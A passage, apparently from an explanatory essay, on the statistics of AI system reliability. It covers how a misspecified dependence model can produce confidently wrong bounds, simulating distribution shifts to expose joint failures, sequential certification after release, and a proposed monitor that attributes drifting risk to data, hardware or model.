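Both guarantees apply only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents used in the tests. They don't require assumptions about how the agents' failures depend on one another, but they do assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of future ones, which is no longer true after a distribution shift.

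### A fitted model that becomes confidently wrong

Another way to get more from limited data is to fit a model of dependence, such as the one-factor model from credit risk. This works if the model is right, but if it is wrong, more data can make the results more misleading.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show this with the three components mentioned earlier, each of which succeeds 60% of the time. The one-factor model that fits their individual and pair rates implies that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time, but another pattern of dependence with the same rates implies 33.0%.

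To be cautious, an engineer might report a lower confidence bound from the fitted model. With 250 tasks, that bound might be 34%, about five percentage points below the estimate. With 2,000 tasks, the margin would shrink to about two points and the bound would rise to 37%. The true figure would still be 33%, so the additional tasks would move the bound further from it.

The researchers simulated this 200 times at each sample size. The bound was meant to be correct, meaning at or below the true value, in 95% of simulations. It came within about one percentage point of that target when the one-factor model was right. When the model was wrong, the bound was correct in only 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000. The bound that assumes nothing about dependence was correct every time, but it was also lower.

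Counting how often all three components succeed together would reveal this error, which no amount of data on individual components and pairs can do. The fitted model predicts 39.2%, while the observed rate would settle near 33%. An engineer should therefore spend some of the testing budget on running the whole combination, even if testing the parts is cheaper.

### Creating the common cause

A company can test the effects of a shift before one happens. The clinics could change the image processing on a set of old scans and run every copy of their program on the altered scans. If half of the 1,000 copies miss an urgent scan, the clinics will have found in an afternoon a joint failure that might not have appeared in ten years of ordinary use.

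Such a test measures how many instances fail once the shift has happened but not how often it happens, so the company needs a separate estimate of that. If the shift causes 500 failures on a bad day and the chance of such a day is at most 1%, it could cause up to five failures a day on average. If the scanner manufacturer's records suggest that such changes happen once in 1,000 days, the average would be 0.5.

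To attribute a result to a particular cause, testers also have to keep everything else the same, or at least check that nothing else made a difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues varied whether agents shared a model. In one setup, they replaced the model in only one of three agents, while the other two ran on the same model throughout. If a busy server or a harder batch of tasks had caused the differences, the link between these two agents should have changed too, but the researchers found no significant change in any of 15 comparisons.

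Tests of this kind leave out causes that nobody has thought of. For example, a test of one Waymo car at a dark junction would have gone well. To reproduce the December backlog, a test would have needed the full number of requests for help, and it might still have left out the effect of stopped cars on other traffic.

Artificial shifts can also differ from real ones. If a company darkens daytime photographs to imitate night, the pictures won't contain headlight glare. A classifier may pass the test and still fail on real night-time photographs, or it may fail the test because of the editing.

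### Monitoring after release

Some evidence can come only from use, so companies continue to test after release. A company that checks its results every day and stops as soon as they look good will sometimes be fooled by a lucky streak. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a method that accounts for this repeated checking. To test whether a system is more than 80% reliable, the company starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success, and halves it after each failure. If the chance of success on each task is at most 80%, whatever the earlier results, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore check the score as often as it likes and certify the system when the score reaches 20, which takes at least 26 tasks.

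The certificate does not reliably indicate how a system performs after a shift. When the researchers added 340 consecutive failures to a certified system's record, the certificate stayed in force, as it mathematically must. Reaching 20 is evidence that the system's reliability was above 80% at some point, not that it still is. The company needs a separate alarm to detect later changes.

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitor that would try to detect such changes and identify their source. It predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. It uses the differences to estimate latent (hidden) levels of risk in the system's data, hardware and model, and adjusts how the system uses each of the three. For example, if answers became worse only on one type of chip, the monitor might raise its estimate of the hardware risk.

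This could shorten a persistent fault like the 30-day routing error in Claude's servers. But Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show how much risk comes from each source, just as the stopped cars in Wuhan had several possible explanations.

In their introduction, they announce formal guarantees under stated assumptions and an illustrative example, but no test on real failures. One could test the monitor by running it on records from before and during past incidents, then counting how many incidents it detects in time and how many false alarms it raises on ordinary days, but there may be few suitable records. Even if the monitor detected ten out of ten incidents, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate would be only 74%, and that bound would apply only to incidents like those ten.
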